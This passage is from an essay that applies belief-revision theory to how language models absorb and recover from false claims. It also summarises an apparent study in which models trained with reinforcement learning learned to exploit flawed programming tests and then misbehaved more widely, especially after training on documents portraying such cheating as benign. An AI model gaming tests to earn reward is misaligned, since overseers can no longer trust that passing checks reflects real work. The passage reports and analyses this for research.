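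The brain-scan claims show the difference. Suppose a model believes that scans measure activity correctly (*b*), reliably locate seizures (*c*) and show activity throughout the brain (*e*), and so disbelieves the ten percent claim (*f*). Suppose also that *e* is more entrenched than *b*, *c* and ¬*f*. When training adds *f*, the model keeps *e* and gives up *b*, because *e* and *f* together rule it out. It then loses *c* along with *b*.

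| Stage | *f* | *b* | *c* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Disbelieves | Believes | Believes | Believes |
| After learning *f* | Believes | Disbelieves | Disbelieves | Believes |
| After then withdrawing *f* | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Believes |
| After instead learning that *f* is false | Disbelieves | Believes | Believes | Believes |

A model that has withdrawn *f* still believes that either the ten percent claim is true and scans are inaccurate, or the claim is false and scans are accurate and can locate seizures, because this was true in both of its earlier states. If it then learns that scans are accurate, it recovers the belief about seizures and rejects the ten percent claim. A language model trained to answer "I'm not sure" about the claim might likewise need only one reminder to recover the truths it lost. If it needed a separate reminder for each, its training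 would have done more damage than a withdrawal.

### Whether a full return is reasonable

The second postulate is controversial. Suppose someone believes that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that she had no children, and later hears that she did have children. Under the second postulate, this person again believes that she had both a son and a daughter, although the last report mentioned neither. Chopra and colleagues think it is reasonable to return to the earlier belief when the same source makes the denial and then takes it back, because the only reason for doubt has gone. When the last report comes from someone else, the original reason for doubt remains. They consider the postulate too strong in general and propose weaker ones.

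This distinction is awkward to apply to language models. When a model learns *f* from thousands of documents by invented authors and later trains on a correction, no single source has retracted its claim. By this standard, there is less reason to restore all the truths that *f* displaced, even if they had excellent support beforehand.

The second postulate also contradicts AGM if *K* is only a belief set, as Friedman and Halpern explain when discussing a result by Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann. Two agents who start with different beliefs can hold the same beliefs after learning *f*. After *f* is corrected, the second postulate requires each agent to return to its own starting point, which is impossible if the outcome depends only on their present beliefs. The contradiction disappears once *K* includes the ordering. Similarly, two language models that agree on every question about the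 brain could recover different truths after the same correction.

*Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* proves that an agent can't always satisfy both the four postulates and the requirement of relevance, which protects unrelated beliefs from collateral change.

### Which methods recover from false information

Many methods of revision satisfy the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, and they differ in how well they cope with a long series of inputs. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, compared three methods:

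- Conditioning deletes every world in which the new sentence is false, as radical revision does.
- Lexicographic revision moves all the worlds in which the new sentence is true ahead of all the others, and otherwise keeps the old order.
- Minimal revision moves only the most plausible of those worlds to the front.

They then imagined an agent that receives an endless stream of observations. The stream eventually includes every observable truth and only finitely many errors, each of which a later observation corrects. If the denial of every observable claim is also observable, lexicographic revision with a suitable starting order always settles on the complete truth, while the other two methods can fail.

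Conditioning fails because an agent that accepts *f* deletes the actual world, and no correction can bring that world back.

Lexicographic revision works like re-sorting a list of possible worlds, with the newest sentence as the main criterion and older sentences as tie-breakers. After the agent sorts by ¬*f*, its earlier sort by *f* can't break any ties, because worlds that agree about ¬*f* also agree about *f*. So if the agent learns *f*, then any number of other things, then ¬*f*, it ends up with the same order as if it had never learned *f*.

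Minimal revision satisfies the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, so a correction that comes immediately after *f* works perfectly. If the agent learns something in between, however, the correction can erase that too. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl that Friedman and Halpern repeat, an observer sees a strange animal that looks like a bird and then notices that it is red. When an expert says that the animal is actually a mammal, minimal revision makes the observer stop believing that it is red. If a model worked this way, correcting *f* could also remove unrelated truths that it had learned while it held *f*.

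Popular false claims don't meet the theorem's conditions. People keep repeating them, so the errors never stop, and many come after the last correction. Under lexicographic revision, the agent believes the most recent statement about *f*, however many times it has heard the opposite.

The requirement to correct each error separately also matters when training has already spread the falsehood. Deductive Closure Training, for example, trains a model on the consequences of a claim. Suppose a model learns *f*, then trains on "scans are inaccurate", and its developers later correct only *f*. Under lexicographic revision, the model still believes that scans are inaccurate, because it learned that sentence as separate information and nobody has corrected it. Under minimal revision, the model had already inferred the sentence from *f*, so training on it changed nothing, and the model trusts scans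 again once it learns that *f* is false.

A similar distinction applies to belief bases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent automatically discards a merely derived belief once its supporting beliefs are gone, but not a belief in the base. Writing a falsehood's consequences into the training text helps the falsehood spread, and may also let those consequences outlast it.

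### A belief that did not shape later learning

Later training often has nothing to do with correcting a claim, but an earlier belief could still affect what the model learns from it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with models that learn to cheat. When developers use reinforcement learning to teach programming, they usually reward answers that pass automatic tests, and some models learn to exploit flaws in the tests instead of solving the problems. Earlier experiments found that such models can then behave badly in quite different situations, but that this effect largely disappeared when the prompt during training described the exploits as acceptable.

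Jose and Stastny tested whether SDF could give a model the same reassurance in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents (roughly 200 million tokens) in which AI systems that exploit flawed tests help their developers find and fix the flaws. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The central message is more an interpretation than a plain falsehood, but the documents support it with invented history, including a magazine article dated 2035 and a monograph from Cambridge University Press.

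The model seemed to accept the message. It described test exploitation more favourably than the original model did, both in answers to direct questions and in related tasks, and it kept doing so when challenged. It also judged its own exploits more leniently.

Jose and Stastny next trained the models with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. By the end, the models that had learned to exploit the tests did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then measured misbehaviour with ten scores from automated interviews and simulated situations, and averaged them for each training run. The documents made misbehaviour worse. Runs that began with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There were only four runs with documents and five without, but the ranges don't overlap, and the runs with documents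 had higher averages on all ten scores.

One of the ten scores complicates the comparison because it rose from about 0 to about 0.9 after training on the documents alone, and Jose and Stastny are not sure why. The table leaves that score out.

| Average of the other nine scores | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| After learning to exploit flawed tests | 0.298 | 0.432 |
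| Increase | 0.033 | 0.134 |

The documents therefore made little difference to these scores at first, but the scores later rose four times as much with them. When the model with the documents trained on a version of the problems it could not exploit, its score reached only 0.334, so most of the increase came from learning to cheat, not from reinforcement learning in general. This model also started cheating sooner, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because both groups ended up cheating at nearly the same rate and a model almost stops changing once all its attempts earn the same reward.

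A second experiment showed that training on documents can change what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents in which AI systems that exploit tests also tend towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. Learning to cheat did not noticeably change how often the original model gave consequentialist reasons. But a model that learned to cheat after training on the documents gave clearly more consequentialist answers than the documents or the cheating produced alone. Jose and Stastny also cite a 2026 experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues, in which documents linked certain cheese preferences to pro-America values, and training a model in one then brought out the other.

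Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association but, at the scale they tested, has difficulty overriding an old one. The amount of text does not explain the difference, since the successful experiment used about a third as many documents. But one experiment used documents to produce a trait and the other used them to prevent one, which may be harder whether or not the association is old. Both experiments also used a single model and a single set of programming problems.

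### A changed answer with an unchanged ordering

The theory of repeated revision suggests a simple reading of the main result, in which the documents changed the model's answers but not its ordering. The philosopher Frank Ramsey's test for conditional beliefs makes this more precise. An agent believes "if *p*, then *q*" when it would believe *q* after revising its beliefs by *p*. Let *p* be "this model exploits flawed tests" and *q* be "this model behaves well in general". The documents led the model to endorse something close to "if *p*, then *q*". Reinforcement learning then made *p* true, and the model's behaviour did not match *q*.

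On this reading, the questions tested only the model's current beliefs, in which it was not yet a cheat. The effect of the later training depended on whether, further down the ordering, worlds where the model cheats but otherwise behaves well ranked above worlds where it cheats and is generally bad. Pretraining had presumably ranked the second kind higher, and the documents did not reverse that. Treating reinforcement learning as a revision is a simplification, since nobody told the model that it was a cheat. But it fits the view of Marks and colleagues that training a model to do something is also evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

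This reading explains why the documents failed to help, but not why they did harm. If the ordering had stayed the same, the models with and without documents should have changed by about the same amount. The models with them changed four times as much, so some part of the ordering must have moved in the wrong direction.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the old association between cheating and bad behaviour, and that this outweighed the documents' reassuring message. Their published sample document makes this plausible, because it opens with an AI system that went wrong by chasing points and keeps returning to the idea that people once saw such behaviour as a threat. Negation Neglect reports a similar pattern, in which documents that repeated a claim to reject it made models believe it. The later training also provides some indirect evidence. Prompts that describe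 the exploits as acceptable still worked on the model trained on the documents, but one of them became unreliable, even though it repeated what the documents had taught.

However, nobody has measured the association directly. Before any reinforcement learning, researchers could give the models a neutral description of an AI system that exploits tests and have them predict how it behaves elsewhere. If Jose and Stastny are right, the model trained on the documents should predict worse behaviour than the original model, even though its stated opinion of exploits is more favourable. Another set of documents could give the reassuring message without mentioning threats or misbehaviour. If training on that set also made behaviour worse, repetition of the old association would not be the cause.

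The consequentialism experiment also counts against the simple reading, because its documents could only have affected later learning by changing the ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation called improvement that could cover this case. It makes a sentence more plausible without making the agent believe it, so the agent accepts it more readily later. If the original model had no view about whether cheats are consequentialists, a small improvement would be enough to break the tie, but the same improvement might be far too small to overcome a strong association from pretraining. Jose and Stastny make a similar point about scale, since they used hundreds of millions of tokens and pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions.

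In a related study, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained models on documents about well-behaved AI. The models improved on tests that resembled the documents, but the improvement disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training in reasoning.

A model's answers about a false factual claim could also be a misleading guide to how the claim affects its learning. A model might repeat the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, yet learn neuroscience as if it had never encountered that claim. Or it might deny the claim after a correction but still discount brain scans whenever it learns something new. A tester could check by training the corrected model on a new scan result and asking what follows from it. If the model has really recovered, it should draw the same conclusions as a model that never held the claim.

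### Reversing an edit

There is little direct evidence on whether correcting a false claim restores the true beliefs it displaced. RippleEdits and MQuAKE, the main tests of how edits spread, measure a model after an edit but don't test it again after a correction. The closest result comes from the Negation Neglect experiments, where a model trained to deny that Vesuvius erupted in 2015 came to believe in the eruption soon after the denials stopped. This suggests that training a denial can leave the falsehood easy to revive. But the model was still training on documents about the eruption, so it may have learned the belief then.

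A small edit seldom displaces other beliefs, so the question matters most after SDF or consistency training. An experimenter would first have to confirm that the falsehood had changed other beliefs, and could then train one copy of the model to deny *f* and another to say that it doesn't know. Neither copy's training data would mention scans or seizures. If the model follows the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, the belief that scans are accurate should return in the first copy but not in the second. If it returns in neither, the experimenter could count how many examples each copy needs to relearn it, and compare this with the number needed by a model that never learned it. Much faster relearning in the copies would mean that training had suppressed the belief without erasing it.

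Developers who kept a record of the edit can undo it more reliably by subtracting it from the weights. This is possible because both ROME and the LoRA training that Jose and Stastny used add a known change to the original weights. If nothing else has changed since, subtraction restores the earlier model exactly, including its beliefs and their ordering. No form of AGM contraction can do this, because contraction works only on the agent's present beliefs.

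Subtracting the edit is less reliable if the model has trained on other things since. Let *W* be the original weights, Δ₁ the edit and Δ₂ the later training. The current weights are *W* + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and subtracting the edit leaves *W* + Δ₂. But training produced Δ₂ while the edit was in place. If the model began to treat scans as inaccurate during that time, and later training reinforced this, the distrust may be part of Δ₂ and remain after the edit is subtracted.
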